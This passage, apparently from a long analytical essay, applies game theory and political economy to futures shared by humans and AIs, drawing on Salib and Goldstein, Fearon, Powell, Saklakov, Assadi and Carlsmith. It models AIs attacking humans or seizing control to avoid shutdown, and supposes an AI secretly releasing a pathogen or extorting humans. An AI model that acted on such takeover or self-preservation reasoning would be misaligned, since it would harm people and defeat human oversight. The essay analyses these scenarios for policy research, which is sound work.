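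- *Would the controller be good?* Leaders who obeyed a court or board that ruled against their use of AI, at real cost to themselves, would be encouraging. Leaders who ignored it would be strong evidence the other way.
- *How bad would a bad controller be?* It matters whether powerful people change their aims when they hear good arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator might come to understand and pursue what is good. Its answer is that politicians today pick advisers who already share their outlook, and a dictator could pick AI advisers the same way.
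- *Can a multipolar world avoid catastrophe?* The record of attacks with stolen or freely available models bears on this directly, especially whether defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them.
- *How much good would come of many lawful agents trading?* The 0.9 in the second calculation should fall if agents find ways to extort each other that the law can't stop.
- *How much would survive if AIs in a multipolar world did not converge?* If agents that fail to cooperate mostly just miss good deals, 0.1 is too low. If their conflicts destroy other people's property, it may be about right.

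Some people who work on these risks have become more worried about the controller. In a comment under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill reports that participants he surveyed at a meeting in February 2026 ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just ahead of misaligned AI. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they probably weren't representative. He also thinks this community puts 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labor into AI safety as into preventing such concentration. In the model, someone who puts c at 0.5 should want to know the chance of a good controller at least as much as a better estimate of c.

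### Surviving and flourishing

The first calculation compares a human future with an AI future but treats the quality of the human future as fixed. Forethought's "Better Futures" essays examine how much could be gained by improving it.

The model approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

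Forethought uses an S of 80% and an F of 10% as an example. Raising F by one percentage point gains 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. Raising S by one point gains 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, so a point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of S. Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each variable's shortfall from 100%. Cutting the shortfall in F (90%) by 1% gains 0.0072, and cutting the shortfall in S (20%) by 1% gains 0.0002, a ratio of 36. Across the range of values Forethought considers reasonable, the ratio runs from 1.9 to 9,801, and Forethought settles on about 100.

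That ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, so it can mislead if one is much harder to work on. In the example, adding one point to F raises it by a tenth, and nobody knows how to make the whole future a tenth better. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel. Multiplying the estimates would still favor flourishing by about 100 to 1. The essay concludes only that the two problems deserve comparable priority, which seems wiser because difficulty is the estimate it calls least certain.

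Preventing AIs from replacing humans fits awkwardly into this scheme. The essay treats a future as a near-total loss only if it is worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one. If a human future is worth 10% of the best, an AI civilization is worth 2.2% with c at 0.2, and 0.5% with no chance of convergence. Every AI civilization in the first calculation would therefore count as surviving with less flourishing. Forethought says it doesn't want to win the argument by relabeling work against AI takeover in this way, but the belief still affects the comparison. Lowering the chance of replacement by one point gains 0.00078 with c at 0.2 and 0.00027 with c at 0.8, while raising F by one point gains 0.008. Raising F therefore gains about 10 times as much for the doubter and 30 times as much for the believer.

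Another reason to discount work on survival is that a world that needed saving was probably badly run. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world, so its expected F is only 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% before taking this into account. This has the opposite effect to the earlier correction, in which an extinction caused by AIs was evidence that the AIs were bad successors. Both the future that someone saves and the one they prevent may be worse than average.

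Hutchinson hesitates to shift far from preventing extinction for a different reason. She thinks the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries, while extinction is clearly permanent. A commenter, Ben Millwood, replied that preventing extinction now has a lasting effect only if the risk later drops and stays very low. People usually expect settling space to lower the risk in this way, but it might also make values and institutions permanent.

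Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, cautions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a low F need not mean a bleak future. Today's world without any harm or pain might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, below 1% of what it could be. He now says 5% to 10%, largely because of the possibility of trade. Forethought doubts that most people will come to agree on what is good, but thinks a minority who do might get most of what they want through trade. For example, most people could turn the Milky Way into their preferred utopia and leave the other galaxies to a small group of total utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

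Such a bargain needs both liberal norms and someone who wants the right things. AIs that kept every contract but cared only about paperclips would trade only for more paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that one group could threaten to do something another finds horrible unless the other meets its demands. If bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

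Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone with the right values. That favors a multipolar strategy even for someone who doubts that AIs will adopt liberal norms by themselves, as long as humans can write and enforce the rules for trade.

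## What game theory says about cooperation among AIs

Whether AIs would adopt liberal norms depends partly on whether they would benefit from keeping agreements. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It gives conditions under which keeping agreements benefits even agents that care about nobody else, but it can't show that AIs will meet those conditions.

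### When keeping agreements pays

Suppose two AIs exchange goods every day, and each can either deliver what it promised or cheat. Each gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI gets more by cheating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish AIs that meet only once will both cheat and get 1 each.

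Repeated dealing changes this, because each AI can punish the other later. Suppose each delivers until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. An AI that always delivers gets 3 in every round, while an AI that cheats gets 5 once and 1 from then on:

Delivering: 3 / (1 − δ)

Cheating: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

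An AI that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so delivering is at least as good as cheating when δ, the weight the AI gives each round relative to the one before, is 0.5 or more.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the interaction will end. An AI might care about the future as much as the present, but if its developer has a 30% chance of replacing it before each new round, its discount factor is 0.7. A known end date is worse for cooperation. Neither AI has anything to lose by cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then. Since both will cheat in the last round anyway, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

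Victims don't always notice cheating, either. If they notice with probability d, the minimum discount factor rises to:

1 / (1 + d)

At d = 0.4 the minimum discount factor is 0.71, so the AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would now cheat. At d = 0.1 the minimum is 0.91. A bigger gain from cheating also makes cooperation harder. If the gain were 20 instead of 2, with d at 0.4, the minimum would be 0.96.

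Sharing news of cheating makes cooperation much easier to sustain. Suppose an AI trades with ten others, each of which notices cheating 40% of the time, and all ten stop cooperating once any of them notices. The most tempting plan is to cheat all ten at once, but the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 99.4%. The minimum falls back to about 0.5. This is why Millidge wants AIs to remember who cheated whom and to be able to talk. But the calculation assumes that the partners notice independently, and ten copies of one model might all miss the same trick.

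None of this guarantees cooperation, because mutual cheating is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no AI can do better by changing only its own choice. This is true at every discount factor, since delivering to a partner who always cheats loses 1 per round. So the theory explains how cooperation could last among selfish AIs, but not how it would begin. It applies equally well to a cartel, in which AIs keep their promises to each other and cheat everyone else.

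### From attack to trade

Salib and Goldstein multiply the same payoffs by a thousand to model humans and unaligned AIs of roughly human ability. In their model, humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
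| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is again the better choice whatever the other side does, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein attribute this to current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company has a strong incentive to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, because the company gets the benefit while everyone bears the risk that the old AI will fight back.

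Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

A right not to be shut down works only with some payoffs. Suppose humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs would obey, because rebelling against humans who exploit them yields only 1,000, and humans would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to divide, since AIs need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honoring a right that costs them money.

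Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In one of the paper's examples, a seller values some goods at 1, and a buyer values them at 6 and pays 3. Each ends up with 3. Without a court, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two trading AIs. A court that makes cheaters pay compensation lowers the payoff from cheating a partner who delivers from 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

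Contract rights for AIs depend on two other kinds of rights. Without property rights, someone could take what an AI had earned. Without the right to sue for damage (tort law), a human could force an AI to work by threatening to delete it.

Each trade earns only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly and can attack only once. After 1,667 rounds, the total gains from trade exceed 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required.

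That holds only for very patient parties. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that trade daily can therefore tolerate about a 20% chance each year that their dealings end, while those that trade weekly can tolerate only about 3%. Salib and Goldstein stress that the payoffs are only illustrative, but whatever the exact numbers, the yearly gains from trade have to be large compared with what an attacker could seize. Trade also makes the other side richer, which increases the gain from attacking it.

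Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those linking it to conflict by about two to one. But human trading partners usually keep needing each other, and it isn't clear that AIs would keep needing humans.

### The limits of the trade model

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium, because a party that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. A party should therefore trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. That likelihood must be at least 50% if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each, but only 17% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still easy to control, partly because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a sacrifice and therefore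 a believable sign that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether AIs would get these rights anyway, which is close to the convergence claim. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbors in close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms, with little reliance on the law. On an extreme version of this view, humans and AIs would respect each other's property simply because it benefits them. Salib and Goldstein doubt this, because informal norms work best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. They think an economy full of AIs would need formal law because it would be huge and impersonal.

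Humans also have to keep offering something AIs want. Because of comparative advantage, AIs could be better than humans at every job and still hire them. Similarly, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes, because the half hour it would take her to do them herself would cost her $500 in other work.

Whether cooperation protects humans depends on which resource AIs are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they gain by hiring humans to maintain their servers, because humans don't run on chips. If they are short of energy, feeding and housing humans uses energy they need. Salib and Goldstein concede that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

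Trade would also fail to restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Rights might help an AI become that powerful by letting it earn money and spend it on weapons or on improving itself. War would then start later but be much worse for humans.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. They would not give AIs the right to make copies freely. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, because losing that production would hurt AIs much more than humans.

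Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player. They think this may not be much of a simplification, because millions of copies with the same goals could act together, and the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. Their argument is therefore relevant to premise 3 (that AIs would apply liberal norms to humans), but it doesn't directly support the idea that having many independent AIs makes humans safer.

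### Why rational parties go to war

War destroys things, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes go to war anyway.

Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of winning a war against humans over some resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the resources' value by fighting. On average, the AI would get 60% of that value from war and humans would get 20%. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the AI between 60% and 80% of the resources and humans the rest.

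Humans and an AI may miss a peaceful bargain if they disagree about who would win a war. If humans think the AI's chance is only 40%, they expect 0.5 from war and will offer the AI no more than 0.5. That is less than the AI expects from war, so it fights. The AI could say that it is stronger than humans think, but a weak AI would say the same thing. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs.

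An indivisible prize may also prevent a settlement. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem is commitment. Two parties could toss a coin for the prize if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Commitment is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose humans would win a war against AIs with probability 0.9 now but only 0.2 later. The winner keeps everything, which is worth 1 per period, and war lowers the humans' payoff by 0.1 in each of the two periods.

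- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total.
- If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now. Later, if the AIs make the offers, they will offer humans only what humans could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The total is 1.1.

So humans attack, even if the AIs offer them everything in the first period. Both sides would do better if the AIs could credibly promise humans 0.7 later. Humans would then get 1.7 in total and the AIs 0.3, whereas a war now would leave the AIs with nothing on average, assuming it also reduces their payoff by 0.1 per period. But once the AIs are strong, nothing makes them keep the promise.

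A slower shift can preserve the peace. In this example, humans have no reason to attack if their later chance of winning is at least 0.7. The drop in their chances must be smaller to keep the peace when more is at stake in the future. With ten periods and a single drop after the first, humans' chance of winning could fall by only about 0.02 before they had a reason to attack.

Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind three kinds of conflict: preventive wars like the one in this example, attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and fights over things that affect future bargaining power. Rights for AIs affect future bargaining power because an AI that gets property and computing power today can demand more tomorrow. Humans might therefore refuse a concession that would otherwise do them little harm.

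A rising power can try to reassure the other side. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states often create demilitarized zones or give up weapons programs for this purpose. AIs could similarly accept limits on how many copies of them run. Humans build the rising power in this case, so they could also build it more slowly, which declining states usually can't do.

### Hidden harm and extortion

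In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett cites Fearon to show that different values alone don't cause war. The commenter who raised the pandemic example replied that AIs could gain from harm that nobody bargains over. For example, if humans were mismanaging their part of a contract and an AI expected to double its wealth if they got sick and died, it might well release a pathogen despite a 40% chance of getting caught.

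In Fearon's account, there should be a deal that both sides prefer to war. Here, humans would pay the AI not to start a pandemic, which is extortion. The commenter argued that an AI able to do the harm in secret may not be able to threaten it in public. And if humans paid, the same AI or another could soon demand far more. As AIs got stronger, the terms would get worse, until AIs offered humans a painless death if they didn't resist, which would still be better for both sides than a war.

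Barnett answered that a pandemic would be a bad gamble in the near term, because humans will still control most of the physical world and the survivors would retaliate. He also doubted that extortion would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He would be satisfied with something like a comfortable retirement.

Barnett is right about what Fearon showed, but Fearon's argument compares peace with war, not with a world without AIs. If humans had a 2% chance of winning a war and AIs would lose 1% of the total by fighting it, humans could demand at most 3%. If AIs had made the economy a hundred times larger, 3% of it would still be three times what humans have today. This is the best case for Barnett's view. But the humans' share shrinks toward zero as their chance of winning and the AIs' losses from fighting approach zero.

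The secret pandemic is mainly a problem of detection. In the repeated game, an AI with a discount factor above 0.71 wouldn't cheat even with only a 40% chance of getting caught. But it might gain far more from a pandemic than from cheating on one trade, and the pandemic might kill the people who would have punished it.

Another commenter compared AIs to corporations and states, which are often ruthless, though institutions keep them mostly useful. The critic replied that the humans who run corporations need breathable air and AIs don't, and that many AIs with identical goals could coordinate far better than any bureaucracy.

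A third commenter, who works on controlling untrustworthy AIs, wants developers to pay these AIs for their work. Barnett objected that a promise of payment is worth little unless the law protects the AI's money and its freedom to spend it. The commenter agreed that legal rights would help, but pointed out that governments could take those away too. The commenter thought they and Barnett disagreed mainly about how AI will develop, because Barnett expects more gradual progress, with abilities spread among more AIs. On Fearon's account, gradual progress would make war less likely.

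### When an AI gains by taking control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AI that humans might shut down. The AI earns 1 per time step, and in each step humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead seize control, which always works, costs it C once and ends the risk of shutdown. Its gain from seizing control is:

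δ / (1 − δ) − C − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − p))

With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the AI gains by seizing control if the cost C is below 48.75, or about 49 steps' earnings. With δ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, C has to be below 3.74. With δ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the AI wouldn't seize control even if C were zero.

Patience makes an AI more dangerous in Saklakov's model but more trustworthy in the repeated game. Saklakov's AI earns as much without humans as with them, so seizing control protects its future income, whereas cheating in the repeated game destroys that income. If losing human trading partners halved the patient AI's earnings, it would no longer gain by seizing control, even at no cost. It would also have nothing to gain if humans never shut it down (p = 0), which supports Barnett's case for legal protection.

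Saklakov's formal results cover one AI and one human authority. The limit on C follows directly from the formula. The theorem that an aligned AI never seizes control is true almost by definition, because the model represents alignment as a very large C.

The other theorem concerns trust, and its proof is informal. Mutual trust can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by seizing control, but not if it would gain, because humans should then shut it down first. Saklakov also rules out stable peace when the AI would neither gain nor lose, which is too strong. Such an AI has no reason to abandon cooperation, so mutual trust would still be a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one.

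For a world of several AIs, Saklakov offers only a conjecture that if even one has a nonnegative incentive to seize power, it could draw all the others into conflict. Adding AIs makes it more likely that at least one has such an incentive. But the other AIs might also stop an attempt, which Saklakov's model rules out by assuming that every attempt succeeds. With δ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, an AI that would get nothing if it failed needs slightly more than a 50% chance of success to gain by trying. Rivals strong enough to stop most attempts would therefore remove its incentive.

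### Parties too weak to retaliate or trade

If a victim can neither punish an attacker nor offer it anything, no discount factor is high enough to protect the victim, because the attacker loses nothing by attacking. Humans often treat wild animals this way, clearing forests because working around the animals would cost too much. Barnett thinks AIs would treat humans better, partly because humans can negotiate and make agreements, and might be able to enhance themselves or upload their minds. But being able to make an agreement doesn't give the other side a reason to keep it. Weak humans would need to be protected by AIs that cared about them or had their own reasons to punish anyone who harmed them.

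### What a multipolar strategy would need

Rough parity among AIs gives each a reason to keep its agreements with the others, because none can attack without risking defeat. Parity protects humans only if some AIs would lose by letting others rob humans. Rival AIs that could merge, or divide what they took, might have no reason to protect humans. A policy that keeps several developers in business should therefore also aim for AIs whose interests depend on different groups of humans.

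Humans also need each side's share of wealth to roughly match what it could win by force. At first, humans will own nearly everything. Suppose AIs came to have an 80% chance of winning a war for all the wealth, and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting. They would then expect war to leave them with 70% on average, and in a single bargain they would accept nothing less. Property rights alone might not give them that much, especially if AI wages fall to subsistence, as Lukas Finnveden expects. Gains from future trade could make AIs accept less, but only while humans still had something to sell.

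Cheating is easier to detect when independent parties watch one another and share what they find. Several developers could do this, though each has commercial reasons to hide its own AIs' misbehavior. Salib and Goldstein suggest making AIs log what they use computing power for and cooperate with monitoring. But detection deters cheating only if someone punishes it. Researchers can test this in experiments with groups of AI agents.

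Slow shifts in power may be the hardest condition for a multipolar strategy to meet, because developers race each other. A central project could go slower, but might alarm other countries. Forethought's idea of making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models would keep developers closer in capability. But it would not slow the shift in power from humans to AIs, and might speed it up by spreading advanced models more widely.

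## Whether competition erodes values or corrects mistakes

The results on repeated games assume that each agent's goals are fixed. But over long periods, competition can change which goals are common, because agents that gain wealth and territory can make more agents like themselves. Some writers expect this to erode most of what people care about. Others expect competition among firms, parties and governments to keep exposing mistakes, as it has in liberal societies so far.

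### A future that nobody chose

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

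An evolutionary future could be good. Barnett, for example, is glad that farming spread. Such a future counts as value erosion only if it falls far short of what was possible. Assadi thinks it easily could fall that short, because being good is different from being good at spreading, even if the two overlap. For example, digital minds that people can copy and edit might get steadily better at their jobs and lose whatever the jobs don't require. In an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, they would stop being conscious.

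This can be hard to believe in a rich modern country, where many inefficient practices survive. Many governments, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. People now live far above subsistence, but if growth eventually reaches physical limits, a rising population could use up the surplus. Technology also now changes too fast for any one set of practices to drive out the rest, but if progress slowed, selection would have time to work.

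He describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that nobody wants.
- Competitors could restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves.
- Defense could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders were in this position until other people had ships that could reach them.

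If someone gives each condition a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. Assadi treats this as a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future (assuming humanity survives). To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to give each condition nearly an 80% chance. But 12.5% is a minimum only if competition is certain to produce an unwanted future whenever all three conditions fail. Someone who thought this only 30% likely would get 3.75% instead.

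Advanced AI might make the conditions easier to meet. Rivals could jointly build "treaty bots," machines that enforce an agreement. This is close to Dai's idea of two AIs building a shared successor. Assadi doubts that the rivals could trust the result. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, set a problem about nuclear disarmament. The winning program for verifying warheads looked legitimate but could be fooled by an object containing very little nuclear material.

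Assadi also suspects that value erosion is hard to stop. He measures its tractability by how much the best realistic effort would lower its probability. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will probably achieve little. This argument works better for the past than for the future, as he partly recognizes elsewhere in the paper. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, but modern governments have limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

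### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how values might erode in present-day institutions. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

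If AIs did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and one with AI security forces wouldn't have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. This could happen without any AI seizing power, and even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Each company would replace its staff because its competitors were doing so. Citizens could ask the state to intervene, but the companies could use their new wealth to influence the state.

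Competition could begin to erode values while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. It considers the case where these teams outperform unaided people but produce work that reflects human values less faithfully. Important parts of the economy and culture could then drift away from those values while humans still nominally do the work.

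*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind and notes that they tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people, voters and courts would have time to catch up. On Assadi's account, a stall would be less welcome because it would also give selection time to work. Whether slower progress would help therefore depends on which kind of erosion is expected.

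### Whether caring is always a handicap

Competition erodes values only if agents that care about something besides winning are at a disadvantage. Carlsmith examined this in a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete. He thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AIs at almost anything, but he distinguishes the workers from the values that direct their work. A parent who can't fight can still protect a child by hiring a security guard. Similarly, humans could lose every job and still see their values prevail if the AIs that replaced them worked for those values.

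An agent with good values might also copy whatever its rivals do. Paul Christiano called the assumption that this works "strategy-stealing". An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy minds can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximizer would, and differ from it only in how it eventually uses them. In that case, its values don't put it at a competitive disadvantage, because it can wait to act on them until it has the resources.

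Some spending on care can't be postponed, though. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends something on leisure and on looking after the sick, and grows by 4%. After 100 years the second group owns 28% of the total, and after 500 years less than 1%. But it is also 50 times richer after the first century than it was at the start. If everyone respects property, the second group may not mind its shrinking share very much, but it will mind if the other group can outbid it for land and energy, or if the peace breaks down. Liberal norms would therefore make this kind of erosion much less harmful without stopping it.

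Carlsmith worries most about "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it has a reason to agree to a slower race. Such agreements can prevent waste that all the competitors dislike, but they can't restrain locusts, which value the consumption itself.

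Less exotic agents could have an advantage too. An agent that lies might beat an honest one, and an agent that has to protect fragile humans might lose to one that doesn't. An agent that stops to consider whether its plans are right might act too late.

How much this matters depends partly on whether a group can defend what it has. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He also points out that locusts would need to be very intelligent, and that they would be conscious if every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Kindness to the weak seems less likely to survive. He tentatively concludes that the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the dangers posed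 by whoever does the restraining.

### Checking the arguments for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib think writers who worry about the far future have paid too little attention to how institutions respond to trouble. In *Liberalism Forever*, they identify what each standard argument for markets and democracy assumes, then ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would make that assumption false.

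One argument is that markets gather information. Workers and shoppers know many things they couldn't write down, and they reveal them by choosing among real products at real prices. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet planners, but Goldstein and Salib doubt it could get this knowledge out of people without something like a market.

They think other arguments will get stronger. AI should make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. People who expect to live for thousands of years will also have selfish reasons to look after the distant future. But the argument that elections pool what voters know will get weaker, because new technology may make individual predictions very accurate anyway.

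Goldstein and Salib's treatment of monopoly is less convincing. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that whoever reaches the resources of space first will keep them. Goldstein and Salib answer that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads and no longer dominate their markets, because hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. But while a substitute for oil can be made from resources the oil company doesn't own, any substitute for a hoarded star would require matter and energy that might all have owners already.

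The argument about efficiency has a larger gap. Economists can prove that, under certain conditions, markets reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The proof takes people's wants as given. A market among locusts could also be efficient in this sense, so efficiency does not protect against competition that changes what agents want.

### Which people a ruler needs

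Goldstein and Salib's argument about democracy relies partly on selectorate theory, which explains how leaders spend money in terms of the "winning coalition", the people whose support is enough to keep a leader in office. Suppose a leader can spend 1,000 units either on gifts to the coalition or on cleaner air that is worth 2 units to every resident. If the coalition has 50 members, the gifts are worth 20 units to each member, so the leader gives gifts. In a democracy with 10,000 voters, the coalition has 5,001 members and the gifts would be worth only about 0.2 units to each, so the leader cleans the air.

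This reasoning doesn't depend on voters having jobs. If AIs took over most work, voters could demand heavy taxes on AI and live on the proceeds, and their spending would keep companies interested in what humans want. Goldstein and Salib think that if a single private company owned all the AI labor, voters would find it politically easy to take its wealth and redistribute it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments living on AI taxes because of research on "rentier states" such as the Gulf oil monarchies. Goldstein and Salib reply that this research concerns states whose income comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. They argue that if citizens own the AIs, the state still depends on those citizens, who could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production. They add that Norway has great oil wealth and a responsive government.

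The reply depends on who owns the AIs. A government project with the only advanced AI would own its main source of income and need few people to run it, much like an oil monarchy. Norway was also a stable democracy before it found oil, so its example shows that good institutions can survive sudden wealth, but it is little evidence about countries whose institutions were already weak.

Elections also help rulers make believable promises. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich offer to share their wealth when the poor threaten revolution. The poor turn the offer down because they expect the rich to withdraw it once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, since a vote is hard to take back. Powell found the same kind of commitment problem behind many wars.

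The model explains why the powerful make concessions to people who could overthrow them. Goldstein and Salib consider whether AI surveillance and soldiers could make human revolt hopeless. They answer that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous, and that AI agents with their own goals might press rulers to share wealth. But rulers who feared only the AIs would have reason to share with the AIs, and humans might get nothing.

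In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive because rulers would no longer need a human coalition. In the example above, that would shrink the coalition from 5,001 people to a few dozen, and the leader would go back to giving gifts.

Viktor Orbán left power in Hungary in 2026 after losing an election badly. Bálint Madlovics and Bálint Magyar argue in *Histories and Futures of Liberalism*, a RevDem series on a Central European University site, that he left because he couldn't use violence against people who had already mobilized. If they are right, voters removed him only because he lacked forces that would have kept him in office. A ruler with AI police might have such forces.

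Even without AI, the institutions that are supposed to correct mistakes are under strain. *Liberalism's cycles of crisis and renewal, with Adrian Wooldridge* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them as under assault in the United States and other advanced democracies. Wooldridge takes consolation in the fact that liberalism has been through such crises before. That is some reason for hope, but governments needed human workers and soldiers during every earlier recovery.

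### Who could lock in their values

Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's argument that AGI makes value lock-in possible because software can be copied exactly and need never stop running. An AGI could therefore keep enforcing the same values on new hardware indefinitely.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a detailed version of the argument, which assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested economic and military power. Goldstein and Salib respond that no such institution has ever existed. Regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all make one less likely to form, so they think the risk of lock-in depends more on politics than on technology. They see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution if AGI arrives in liberal democracies.

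A centralized strategy could be such a path, which is why Forethought worries about coups by whoever controls a single project. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, since no past government had AGI. Carlsmith similarly argues that the century or so in which liberal societies have done well covers only a small sample of possible political systems, and that some of the others might be more competitive and much less pleasant.

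Goldstein and Salib also question how much lock-in would matter. They argue that markets give people what they want even when everyone is selfish, so a society could do well without moral progress. They disagree with Carlsmith, who assumes that in the long run good things have to come from agents who care about them. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest if wellbeing consists of getting what one wants. They accept that lock-in is more worrying if wellbeing depends on particular goods such as pleasure, art or friendship, which a market might stop supplying.

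Another kind of liberal might object to lock-in even in a satisfied society. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* also defends a view called "long-term liberalism", but this version makes the freedom of future people a central goal. People might get everything they wanted and still lack an important freedom if their institutions never let them change their values.

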